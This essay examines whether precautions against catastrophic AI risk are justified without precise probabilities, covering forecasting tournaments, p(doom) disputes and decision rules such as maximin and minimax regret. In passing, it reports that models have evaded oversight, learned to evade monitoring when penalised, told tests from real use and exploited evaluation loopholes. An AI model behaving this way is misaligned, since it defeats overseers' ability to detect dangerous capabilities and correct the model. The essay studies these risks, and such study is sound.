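# Acting on AI risk without precise probabilities: robustness, option value and insurance as replies to the charge of speculation

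## The charge that AI risk work is speculative, and the reply from uncertainty

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes harm on a very large scale, at worst human extinction. Most of the discussion concerns general-purpose AI systems, such as those behind chatbots, which can carry out many kinds of task. A malicious user might use such a system to help build a biological weapon. People might also lose control of the systems themselves. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a situation where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible.

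Researchers, AI companies and governments work to prevent this. They test new models for dangerous capabilities, look for ways to keep AI systems under human oversight and plan for emergencies. Some people want governments to go further and restrict or stop AI development.

Critics object that AI risk work rests on speculation and on probabilities that nobody can justify. Defenders can accept much of this and still hold that modest precautions do not require a confident forecast. They may argue that a precaution does acceptably well across many futures, that it keeps later choices open, or that it works like insurance against a very large loss. All three arguments start from the claim that uncertainty about a catastrophe can be a reason to prepare for one.

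### The charge

The charge comes in two forms. The first is that no forecast of the feared events is reliable, because they have no precedent. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, compare the forecaster's position with an insurer's. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, but nobody has a record of events similar to extinction by AI. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, points out that counting the deaths AI has caused so far would probably yield a very low probability of extinction, but that this number would describe present technology, while the worry is about future technology. A very low estimate based on that record would therefore be as poorly supported as a high one.

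The other form of the charge is that money and attention should follow evidence. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for setting aside long-range forecasts that deserve little confidence and attending to the harms that people can observe today. Narayanan and Kapoor add a political argument. Governments have to set priorities, and they give little attention to the possibility of an alien invasion. If someone announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, any sensible listener would ask for the evidence before acting. A government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people could not simply reject, and a stronger one when the policy is expensive and its burden falls much more heavily on some groups than on others.

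It is possible to accept the first form and reject the second, and that is roughly what the reply from uncertainty does. The critics leave some room for it, because Narayanan and Kapoor themselves concede that by the time concrete evidence of an existential risk exists, it may be too late. (There is also a different reply, which defends the numbers. Hickman (2024), in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, argues that probabilities usefully complement scenario planning, and that they allow others to check who has predicted AI progress well.)

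### The reply in five steps

Written out as an argument, the reply goes like this:

1. Nobody can rule out a catastrophe caused by advanced AI.
2. The loss would be very large and perhaps irreversible.
3. Some measures are cheap and can reduce the danger.
4. Waiting for proof may leave no time to act.
5. So a modest investment in those measures makes sense even without a precise probability of catastrophe.

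Premises 1, 3 and 4 are empirical, so evidence about AI systems and the companies and governments that handle them could in principle show any of these premises to be false. Premise 2 combines a factual question, what a catastrophe would do to people, with a value judgment about how bad that would be. That judgment depends partly on whether one counts only people now alive or also everyone who might have lived later. The argument does not need the larger count, because even a catastrophe short of extinction could endanger billions of lives.

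Premise 3 deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because it combines a claim about cost with a claim about effect. A cheap measure is still a waste if it does not reduce the danger, and a large danger does not guarantee a large reduction. The evidence on effect is mixed. Bengio and colleagues report that attacks designed to draw harmful outputs from AI models have become harder, though users can still sometimes succeed by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. The evidence on loss of control is less clear. Early attempts to stop models from evading oversight reduced the behaviour without eliminating it, and penalising the behaviour can produce models whose outputs evade monitoring. So "can reduce the danger" has some support as a general claim, but the case for each measure has to be made separately.

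Premise 4 is about the order of events. It would be false if clear warning signs reliably appeared early enough for people to respond, or if preparation took very little time.

The conclusion does not follow from the four premises alone. The argument also needs a rule for choosing when nobody can say how likely the outcomes are, and there is no general agreement on which rule to use.

### Uncertainty, probability and expected value

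This debate relies on a distinction between risk and uncertainty that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921. He used *risk* for unknowns whose probabilities people can calculate, as in roulette, and *uncertainty* for those whose probabilities they cannot. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa adopted the terms in their 1957 work on decision theory. (The phrase "AI risk" uses the word more loosely, to mean danger.) In Knight's terms, the critics say that AI catastrophe is a matter of uncertainty that forecasters wrongly present as risk. Those who reply from uncertainty accept that classification and ask what a sensible person would do next.

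A more recent term is *deep uncertainty*. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study from the American research organisation RAND, uses it for situations where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* uses the same three-part definition.

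AI catastrophe seems to meet every condition. Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute over loss of control to disagreements about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. These are disagreements about how the system works. Experts also disagree widely about likelihood. Some call loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to merit attention. People disagree about value too, since they differ on whether to count future generations.

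The definition covers disagreement as well as ignorance, so it is wider than Knight's idea. Suppose that every adviser to a government has a firm estimate, but the estimates differ by a factor of a hundred and nobody can show whose is right. No adviser feels uncertain, but the government is still deciding under deep uncertainty. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, warn that in such cases prediction-based planning can leave the parties arguing about projections without ever getting to solutions, or lead them to pick a solution that fails when the future differs from the prediction.

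A *precise probability* is a single number for how likely an outcome is, such as 3%. An *imprecise probability* is a set or range of probabilities, all consistent with the evidence. Someone who says "between 1% and 5%" in this sense means that the evidence gives no grounds for preferring any number in the range to another, including the midpoint of 3%.

The *expected value* of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Take a town that can build a flood barrier for $2 million. A severe flood would do $100 million of damage, and the barrier would prevent all of it. If the probability of a severe flood during the barrier's lifetime is 3%, then

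- without the barrier, the expected loss is 0.03 × $100 million = $3 million;
- with the barrier, the town loses $2 million for certain.

Building the barrier is better by $1 million. At a probability of 1%, the expected loss without it falls to $1 million, and building is no longer worth it.

Now suppose that the evidence allows anything from 1% to 5%. The expected loss without the barrier is then between $1 million and $5 million. At a price of $2 million, the barrier is worth building if the probability is 5% but not if it is 1%, so expected value doesn't settle the question. But if the barrier cost only $500,000, it would be worth building at every probability in the range, and the town would not need to know which one was right. Cheapness matters so much in premise 3 because a cheap enough measure can be worth its cost at any probability the evidence allows.

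The example also shows what premise 1 has to mean. The town could act without a precise probability because its range started at 1%. If the range had started at zero, it would have included a probability at which the barrier was not worth building at any price. So premise 1 is already a weak claim about likelihood, and "nobody can rule out a catastrophe" is ambiguous. It might mean that *some* probability allowed by the evidence is large enough to matter, as with a range from 0% to 5%, or that *every* allowed probability is, as with a range from 1% to 5%.

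The weaker reading is easier to defend, but the conclusion then depends on whether one uses the optimistic or the pessimistic end of the range. The stronger reading supports the conclusion much more directly, provided that the measure works and is cheap enough, but critics will dispute it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that even the lower published estimates may be vast overestimates. If the premise meant only that a catastrophe is conceivable, it would also be true of an alien invasion. The reply therefore still needs evidence about likelihood, though not a precise probability.

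### The evidence dilemma

Versions of this reasoning have reached governments. The countries at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit in England agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. In its first instalment, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), 75 experts left policymakers to judge how cautious to be about risks that remain ambiguous.

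The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) calls the problem an "evidence dilemma". Because AI sometimes advances quickly and unexpectedly, policymakers will often have to weigh its benefits and risks without a large body of scientific evidence. Early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence might leave society unprepared, and a sudden leap in capabilities could even make mitigation impossible.

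The same edition gives a small example of how late evidence can come. The writing ended on 5 December 2024, and before publication the following month, OpenAI shared early results from a model called o3. They included a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including Bengio, had until recently thought out of reach. He added a note saying that readers should take this advance into account when reading the risk assessments. This is evidence that capabilities can surprise the people who follow them most closely, but it does not show that a dangerous capability would arrive in the same way, which premise 4 would need.

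In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues put the dilemma at the centre of the executive summary and describe its two sides a little differently. They write that early action may entrench ineffective measures and that waiting can leave societies vulnerable, and they add in the introduction that interventions may be "even harmful". The new wording alone does not show much, but the possibility of harmful precautions matters to the argument, because its five steps include the danger of waiting but cover the danger of acting only through the word "cheap".

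The newer edition gives another reason to doubt that proof will come in time. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and they find loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control, based on evidence published before December 2025. They still call loss of control a risk of uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity, and say that managing it could require substantial advance preparation. These claims are close to premises 1, 2 and 4. Bengio and colleagues do not go on to premise 5, because neither edition recommends specific policies.

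In 2025, several AI companies released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out the possibility that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Nobody had shown that the models would help, but the failure to rule it out was enough to justify a precaution mild enough to let the companies release them.

### Modest and strong conclusions

The five steps support at most the *modest conclusion* that society should pay for research, monitoring and preparation. They do not support the *strong conclusion* that governments should halt AI development or restrict it severely. A halt would involve a significant sacrifice, because it would delay further benefits of the kind people already get from general-purpose AI in healthcare, scientific research and education. Someone who wants a halt therefore needs another argument in place of premise 3, and probably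 a firmer claim about likelihood in place of premise 1.

The two sides are closer on the modest conclusion than the tone of the debate suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help on balance "even if the risk is negligible". They reject restrictions on AI development, which they expect would increase the danger. A commenter on their essay reasonably questioned how anyone can be confident that restrictions would make things worse if forecasts in this area are so unreliable. The commenter also asked whether policies should also help if the risk is high.

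Their test is also stricter than the modest conclusion. Better security for hospital computers would pass it, because ordinary criminals attack hospitals too. Research on containing an AI system that deceives its overseers might not pass, because much of its value depends on such systems one day being dangerous. The modest conclusion allows spending on both if the cost is low enough.

Anyone who argues for acting under uncertainty therefore has to say which conclusion the argument supports, because it is easy to move from one to the other without noticing. This is especially easy with policies that fall between the two. Bengio mentions frameworks that require specific safeguards when new evidence of a risk appears, and others that require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model. The first kind places little burden on developers until the evidence appears. The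 burden of the second depends on how hard it is to show that a model is safe. If a few weeks of testing are enough, the requirement is a modest precaution, but if nobody knows how to produce the evidence, it amounts to a halt on new releases.

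## Why AI catastrophe has no agreed probability

Estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity run from roughly zero to near certainty. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gives two extremes among well-known AI researchers. Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability of an existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun believes that it is effectively zero. (An existential catastrophe is extinction or some other disaster from which humanity never recovers. People in the field call its probability "p(doom)".)

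Such a wide spread might mean that one side has overlooked something, or that the evidence does not support any particular number. Field surveyed AI experts and found some support for the first explanation. Many of them knew little about the central ideas of AI safety research, and those who knew least were also the least worried. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, so the survey does not show that knowing less makes experts worry less. Narayanan and Kapoor defend the second explanation, arguing that nobody currently has grounds for a number that a government could justify to the public.

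### Three ways to justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in only three ways: by induction from past cases, by deduction from a theory, or by asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's own judgement.

Induction needs a *reference class*, a set of past events similar enough to the one in question. Choosing the class always takes some judgement. A motor insurer's estimate might shift by about 20% depending on which drivers are included, which insurers can tolerate. In geopolitics the choice is harder. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock notes that a Greek exit from the euro, which had no exact precedent in 2015, could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For extinction by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents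 that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on the most important questions, which are whether anyone will build AI far more capable than people and whether people would lose control of it.

Even a long record may not help if the event lies far outside it. titotal describes a data set of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which the number of deaths per attack follows a regular statistical pattern. Extending that pattern to the whole human population gives a probability of three in a billion that a terrorist attack causes extinction in the next 50 years. But the pattern holds over about three orders of magnitude, and the extrapolation covers another seven. If the trend curved very slightly downwards, the probability could be a thousandth of that or less. AI has caused far fewer deaths than terrorism, so a forecaster could not establish such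 a pattern for AI in the first place.

Deduction needs a theory good enough to make up for the missing record. This is easier for asteroids because scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear weapons tests to calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. Nothing similar exists for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor mention attempts to predict how much computing power human-level AI will need by assuming it needs about as much as the brain. That assumption is far shakier than anything in the asteroid calculation, and it has no bearing on loss of control.

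Without a theory, forecasters often break a catastrophe into stages and multiply the probabilities. titotal shows how this can go wrong with a 2015 prediction by the forecaster Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver assumed that Trump had a 50% chance of clearing each of six hurdles (0.5⁶ is about 1.6%). His likely mistake was to treat the hurdles as independent, when a candidate who clears the early ones is probably stronger than he looked. If the first hurdle had stayed at 50% and the other five had been 80%, the product would have been about 16%, ten times as high. An AI forecast with six stages has the same weakness, and forecasters can't observe the early stages before estimating the later ones.

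The remaining basis for a probability is personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor regard a subjective probability as induction or deduction with the reasoning left out, so a sceptic has to take it on trust. People usually trust forecasters who have a good record on other questions.

### What a track record can show

Suppose forecaster A puts the probability of extinction by AI at 1%, forecaster B puts it at one in a million, and A has the better record. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that A's better record is no reason to prefer A's estimate, because A may be slightly better on everyday questions and still enormously overestimate the probability of rare events.

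Suppose forecasters F and G predict two different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know the true probability of every event. F always reports it. G does too, unless it is below 1%, in which case G reports 1%, even if the true chance is one in a million. F is therefore the better forecaster, but how many forecasts would it take for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better score?

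The answer depends on how one scores them. The *Brier score* is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The *logarithmic score* is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Leaving out constant factors, the calculation runs as follows:

- G's floor makes a difference only when the true probability is below 1%, which is true of one event in a hundred.
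- On those events F's average advantage is about 0.01 on the logarithmic score and 0.01², or 0.0001, on the Brier score.
- Averaged over all events, the advantage is a hundred times smaller: 0.0001 on the logarithmic score and 0.000001 on the Brier score.
- Luck moves a single score by about 0.3. Over N forecasts, it moves the average by about √(0.1/N).

A better forecaster's advantage outweighs luck only after about 1/0.01⁴, or a hundred million, forecasts with the logarithmic score, and about 1/0.01⁶, or a trillion, with the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect a systematic overestimate of rare events from track records.

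This is too strong, because F and G answer different questions, while forecasters in a tournament usually answer the same ones. If F and G did too, they would give identical forecasts on 99 questions out of 100, and the luck on those would cancel out. Roughly a hundred thousand shared questions would then be enough under either scoring rule, and only about a thousand of them would concern events with a true probability below 1%. A direct check needs even fewer questions. If G gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, G has probably overestimated, since that result would have only a 5% chance if 1% were right.

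A test can show that a forecaster overestimates rare events, but only if it includes hundreds of them. There are not hundreds of events that resemble extinction by AI, and a good record of forecasting rare floods or coups might not carry over. The conclusion about AI therefore mostly holds, but it depends much more on the lack of a reference class than on the figure of a hundred million forecasts.

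Narayanan and Kapoor also think that the published estimates are probably too high. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero to something that then happens, which encourages forecasters to err upwards. A forecaster who has only a range in mind does best by reporting its average, which depends mostly on the top of the range. Someone evenly torn between 0.01% and 5% would report about 2.5%. People who believe that AI can change the world are also more likely to become AI researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that other biases may push estimates down, but they leave these aside because they place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom. That rule is reasonable for a debate about restrictions, but it is less obvious that a research budget should have to meet it.

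### The forecasting tournament and its successors

Narayanan and Kapoor consider the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament the most careful attempt to get good estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and test predictions, ran it from June to October 2022, before ChatGPT appeared. Some of the 169 participants were experts on particular risks, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, the plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' forecasting skill, and to use discussion and prizes for accuracy to lead them to shared estimates.

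The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward forecasts about extinction, so they used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this worked in a study of Covid-19 policies. But the method assumes that more effort brings people closer to the truth, and they doubt that it does when there is so little evidence.

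The estimates for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 were:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' median estimate is eight times the superforecasters', and the experts' upper quartile is at least a hundred times the superforecasters' lower quartile. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons, which suggests that part of the disagreement is about how dangerous the world is in general.

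In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. They find this puzzling if participants were sifting evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for confirmation of what they already believed. The people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not about the near future, where they could soon be proved wrong.

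The medians themselves may also be unreliable. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI is common, against 9% of the superforecasters, and that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. The wording of the question may matter even more. The institute surveyed 912 college graduates, and, as titotal recounts, their median estimate for extinction by AI was 2% when they answered in percentages. When they instead completed the phrase "1 in X", after seeing examples of very unlikely events such as death by lightning, it was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. Because both the format and the examples changed, the result does not show which made the difference. Experts and superforecasters have thought about these questions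 more than the public and may be less easily swayed, but nobody had tested that.

A follow-up project tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. (These numbers are not directly comparable with the tournament's, since an existential catastrophe need not kill everyone and the organisers picked people from opposite ends.)

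By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 shorter-run questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the example of the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3%, and the experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. But over all 38 questions, which also covered topics such as renewable energy and bioweapons, the groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with a participant's views on existential risk, so the results don't show which group to believe about extinction.

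More recent surveys show that forecasts have changed, but agreement is harder to find in them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026 both experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a larger impact by 2040 than they had expected nine months earlier. The two groups could still be as far apart as before, and a large impact need not be a catastrophe. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a later round that came closer to the tournament's subject. In that round, experts, superforecasters and the public estimated how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. Even if they all gave the same answer, they could still disagree about how likely extinction is.

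*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, since updated) reports that in March 2026 the average forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, was a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with about 3 percentage points of that from AI. This happens to match the experts' median from 2022, but it averages the forecasts of people who may disagree widely, so it is not evidence that experts and superforecasters have converged on the probability of extinction.

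### The case for stating a number anyway

Hickman, who replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in 2024, thinks numerical estimates are useful even when they are poor. One reason is that the alternative is usually a vague word, such as Narayanan and Kapoor's "negligible", which different readers will take to mean very different things.

Hickman illustrates the point with two people. The first puts the probability of extinction by AI at one in a million, and the second puts it at 10%. Both would worry more after an AI-enabled cyberattack that shut down the US power grid for a day, but the first would move to one in a thousand and the second only to 10.2%. The second already thought such an attack 80% likely, while the first had given it 1%. Comparing these estimates lets each person see what the other expects to happen before any catastrophe.

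The example contains a mistake that helps Hickman's case, because nobody could have caught it if the first person's original estimate had been "very unlikely" instead of a number. A 1% chance of the attack, followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction, already comes to one in 100,000. That is ten times the original estimate, so the numbers cannot all be right.

Hickman also points to forecasts that became more accurate as evidence came in. On Metaculus, the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February, though some commentators had still been predicting that it would not. This is good evidence that unusual events can be forecast, but weaker evidence that extinction can be, because states have invaded each other many times and this question was resolved within weeks. The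 tournament's results so far also do not support Hickman's hope that forecasters' records on short-run questions will show whom to trust about extinction.

Another defence of numbers is that people cannot really avoid them. Suppose a government values the loss from a catastrophe at $1 trillion but refuses to spend $1 billion on a measure that would certainly prevent it. The measure is worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.1%. This threshold is the *break-even probability*, the lowest probability of a loss at which a precaution is worth its cost. If the government goes by expected value, its refusal makes sense only if the probability is lower than that, whether or not any official says so.

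A government's decision implies only an upper or lower limit on the probability of catastrophe, and only given assumptions about costs, effects and the government's decision rule. If the measure would prevent only one such catastrophe in ten, the break-even probability is 1%, and the same refusal is compatible with a much higher risk than if the measure always worked. A minister might also refuse because the money would save more lives elsewhere. The idea is still useful if the question is reversed. *The Economics of p(doom)* acknowledges that it can offer only rough guesses at the probability of doom, so it asks how high a probability a society should tolerate in return for faster economic growth.

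A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a further problem. A decision about a precaution depends on the *baseline risk*, the probability of a catastrophe if the precaution is not taken. For an asteroid this is easy to define, as the probability of an impact if nobody tries to deflect it. For AI it is much less clear, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them useful. A forecaster who says 3% has presumably allowed for a lot of future safety work, without saying how much. If so, one can't conclude from a low number that the work is unnecessary, since the number may be low because the forecaster expects the work to succeed.

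### Cowen and Alexander on radical uncertainty

The economist Tyler Cowen (2023) argues in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* that if nobody can give a defensible probability of AI catastrophe, people should worry less about it. He notes that nobody at the start of printing or of fossil fuels had any real idea of what would follow, and he thinks people can predict the effects of AI no better. He recommends "radical agnosticism", under which every specific scenario is unlikely, including extinction. He also gives a reason to distrust long arguments for doom. Destruction is easy to describe, but nobody can describe in advance how a transformed society will hold together, so people who reason about the future from scratch tend to become more pessimistic the longer they go on.

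This alone would be a poor reason to go ahead. Cowen imagines a reader asking whether he would board a plane if he had no idea whether it could land. He answers that nobody can stay on the ground. Most people now alive have known only an unusual period of slow technological change and, for Americans, relative safety. He thinks this period is ending whatever anyone does about AI. A society that holds back will also face radical uncertainty and may gain nothing by waiting, while one that goes ahead gets cheap intelligence, help with other existential risks and an American lead over China.

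The strongest form of the argument is that both options are deeply uncertain, so the uncertainty favours neither and the foreseeable benefits should decide. This does not infer safety from ignorance, but it works only if the unknown dangers on the two sides are comparable in size. The uncertainties would not cancel if extinction were more likely with rapid AI development than without it, which an agnostic cannot rule out. Cowen is also less agnostic than he recommends. He predicts that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad, and says that no international agreement to slow down is available.

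Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* ("MR" is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). He describes the fallacy as inferring "it will be fine" from "we have no idea what will happen". This summary of Cowen's argument omits his claim that nobody can stay on the ground, which Alexander does not really answer. The criticism does apply to Cowen's earlier step from agnosticism to calling extinction a "distant possibility". Alexander tries three ways of defending that step and tests two of them on a case in which astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth.

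There is no record of approaching starships from which to estimate the chance that one would kill everyone, and for AI the estimate depends on which record one chooses. Very few things have ever threatened to kill everyone, so perhaps the estimate should stay low without a strong argument to raise it. About a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture have not killed humanity, which also suggests a probability near 0%. But Alexander says that about a dozen times a more intelligent species has succeeded an earlier one in the human line and wiped it out, which suggests nearly 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor find the same difficulty with reference classes and conclude that policymakers should not use a number. Alexander concludes that one has to make a best guess anyway, and his is 33%.

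One could also argue that extinction has a 1% chance because it is only one of a hundred possible outcomes. The aliens might instead be scientists, missionaries or long dead. Alexander replies that there is no reason to think these outcomes are equally likely, and that inventing another hundred stories about friendly aliens would halve the estimate.

The last defence is that one should assume anything unproven has a probability of zero. Alexander's counterexample is from early 2020, when nobody had yet studied whether the new coronavirus could spread between people, and some doctors said there was no evidence that it could.

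These replies succeed, but Alexander then makes a similar mistake in the other direction. He claims that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. Take four statements: AI will cause extinction before 2050, between 2050 and 2100, after 2100, or never. Someone who knew nothing about the matter would have to give each of them 50%, and the total would be 200%. The result depends on how one divides up the possibilities, which was exactly his objection to the list of a hundred outcomes. (He does not use the 50% rule for AI himself. He says that his 33% comes from having thought about the question a lot.)

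titotal later described a milder version of the same error under the name "humility bias". A man who knows nothing about volcanoes is asked for the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. He doesn't want to sound overconfident, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which makes his modest-sounding answer too high by a factor of 700. Some of Cowen's other critics argue that radical agnosticism actually favours alarm, since most of the conceivable ways to arrange the world contain no people at all. They too are counting possibilities as if each were equally likely.

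Given the uncertainty, people who are sure that AI is safe should be less confident, and so should people who are sure of doom. How much less depends on evidence about AI, and the extent of our ignorance is not such evidence.

The two men also disagree less about what to do than it appears from their exchange. Cowen supports work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, and has funded some of it. He accepts something close to the modest conclusion, and in arguing against pessimism he mainly opposes halting or slowing AI.

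### Deciding without agreement

As with the cheap flood barrier, people who disagree about the probability can still agree about a precaution. If, for simplicity, we treat the follow-up project's estimates of 0.12% and 20% as the two groups' baseline risks, both groups should support a measure that is worth its cost at any baseline risk above 0.05%, and both should reject one that needs a baseline risk of 30%. Their disagreement affects the choice only when the break-even probability falls between their estimates, say at 2%.

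Many measures may well fall in between, however, and Narayanan and Kapoor would not accept 0.12% as a lower limit. Better cost estimates can reduce the number of hard cases. For the rest, a government needs a rule for deciding what to do when some probabilities in its range favour the precaution and others don't.

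## Rules for choosing without a single probability

Decision theorists have proposed many rules for people who cannot settle on a single probability. Some use no probabilities, and others use a range of them. The rules often give different answers in the same case, so anyone who defends precautions by appealing to uncertainty also has to choose a rule and explain the choice.

Suppose a government has three options. It can do nothing about catastrophic AI risk, it can pay for modest preparation such as research and monitoring, or it can restrict AI development strictly. Suppose also, for simplicity, that there are only two possible futures. The illustrative payoffs below measure how well things turn out for society:

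| Option | Benign future | Dangerous future |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 |
| Modest preparation | 98 | 60 |
| Strict restriction | 70 | 80 |

Preparation costs 2 points if the future is benign and gains 60 if it is dangerous. Restriction protects people best in the dangerous future but gives up many of AI's benefits in the benign one. (Its payoff is higher in the dangerous future, which makes sense if the danger comes from more powerful AI that would also bring larger benefits under restriction.)

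If the government knew the probability *p* of the dangerous future, it could compare expected values:

- doing nothing: 100 − 100*p*
- preparation: 98 − 38*p*
- restriction: 70 + 10*p*

Preparation is better than doing nothing when 62*p* is greater than 2, so when *p* is above about 3.2%. Restriction is better than preparation only when 48*p* is greater than 28, so when *p* is above about 58%. At 1% the government should do nothing, and at 10% it should prepare.

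### Rules that use no probabilities

*Maximin* means choosing the option whose worst payoff is highest. If u(a, s) is the payoff of option a in future s, the maximin choice is the option with the largest value of minₛ u(a, s). The worst payoffs are 0 for doing nothing, 60 for preparation and 70 for restriction, so the maximin choice is restriction.

Maximin chooses the option with the best worst-case outcome, even if the dangerous future has a probability of one in a million. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives a similar case, in which one option yields 7 in the first scenario and 6 in the second, while the other yields 15 and 5. Maximin favours the first option because its lowest payoff is 6 rather than 5. That choice would be absurd if the first scenario had a 99% chance of coming true.

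The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a less pessimistic rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets out as a weighted average of each option's worst and best payoffs:

H(a) = (1 − α) × minₛ u(a, s) + α × maxₛ u(a, s)

The weight α runs from 0 to 1 and represents the decision-maker's optimism. In the example, doing nothing scores 100α, preparation 60 + 38α and restriction 70 + 10α. Restriction scores highest when α is below about 0.36, preparation when α is between about 0.36 and 0.97, and doing nothing when α is above about 0.97. But α expresses an attitude, so evidence about AI cannot show that 0.3 is a better value than 0.5. Nor is α the probability of a benign future, because restriction has its best payoff in the dangerous future.

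*Minimax regret* selects the option whose largest regret across the possible futures is smallest. An option's regret in a given future is how much less it yields than the best option would have yielded there. In symbols, the regret of option a in future s is maxᵦ u(b, s) − u(a, s), where u(a, s) is what a yields in s and b ranges over all the options.

| Option | Regret if benign | Regret if dangerous | Largest regret |
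|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Modest preparation | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Strict restriction | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Preparation ranks first because it is never far from the best choice. Many people seem to mean this when they say that a small precaution is sensible whatever happens.

Maximin and minimax regret can favour different choices as the cautious one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake is dying for reasons nobody fully understands. Adding iron acetate would do some harm to the animals that drink the water. Scientists disagree about whether the chemical would save the lake, or whether the lake will recover or die regardless. If the loss of the lake is valued at −12 and the harm to animals at −5, the worst outcome is −17 from adding the chemical and −12 from leaving the lake alone, so maximin favours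 leaving it alone. But the largest regret is 5 from adding the chemical and 7 from leaving the lake alone, so minimax regret favours adding it.

Hansson thinks maximin gives the right answer, because taking precautions means avoiding the worst case. Chisholm and Clarke defend minimax regret partly because it can support a measure that might not work, if the possible damage is large enough. AI safety research is such a measure. If one possible future contains a catastrophe that no research could prevent, paying for research makes the worst case slightly worse (or no different, if extinction makes the cost irrelevant). Maximin would then not support the research, however little it cost.

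### How the list of futures changes the answer

Minimax regret also has a serious weakness. If we add a third future in which doing nothing yields 90 and both preparation and restriction misfire and yield 5, the regrets in that future are 0 for doing nothing and 85 for each of the others. The largest regrets across all three futures are then 80 for doing nothing and 85 for both preparation and restriction, so under this rule the government should do nothing.

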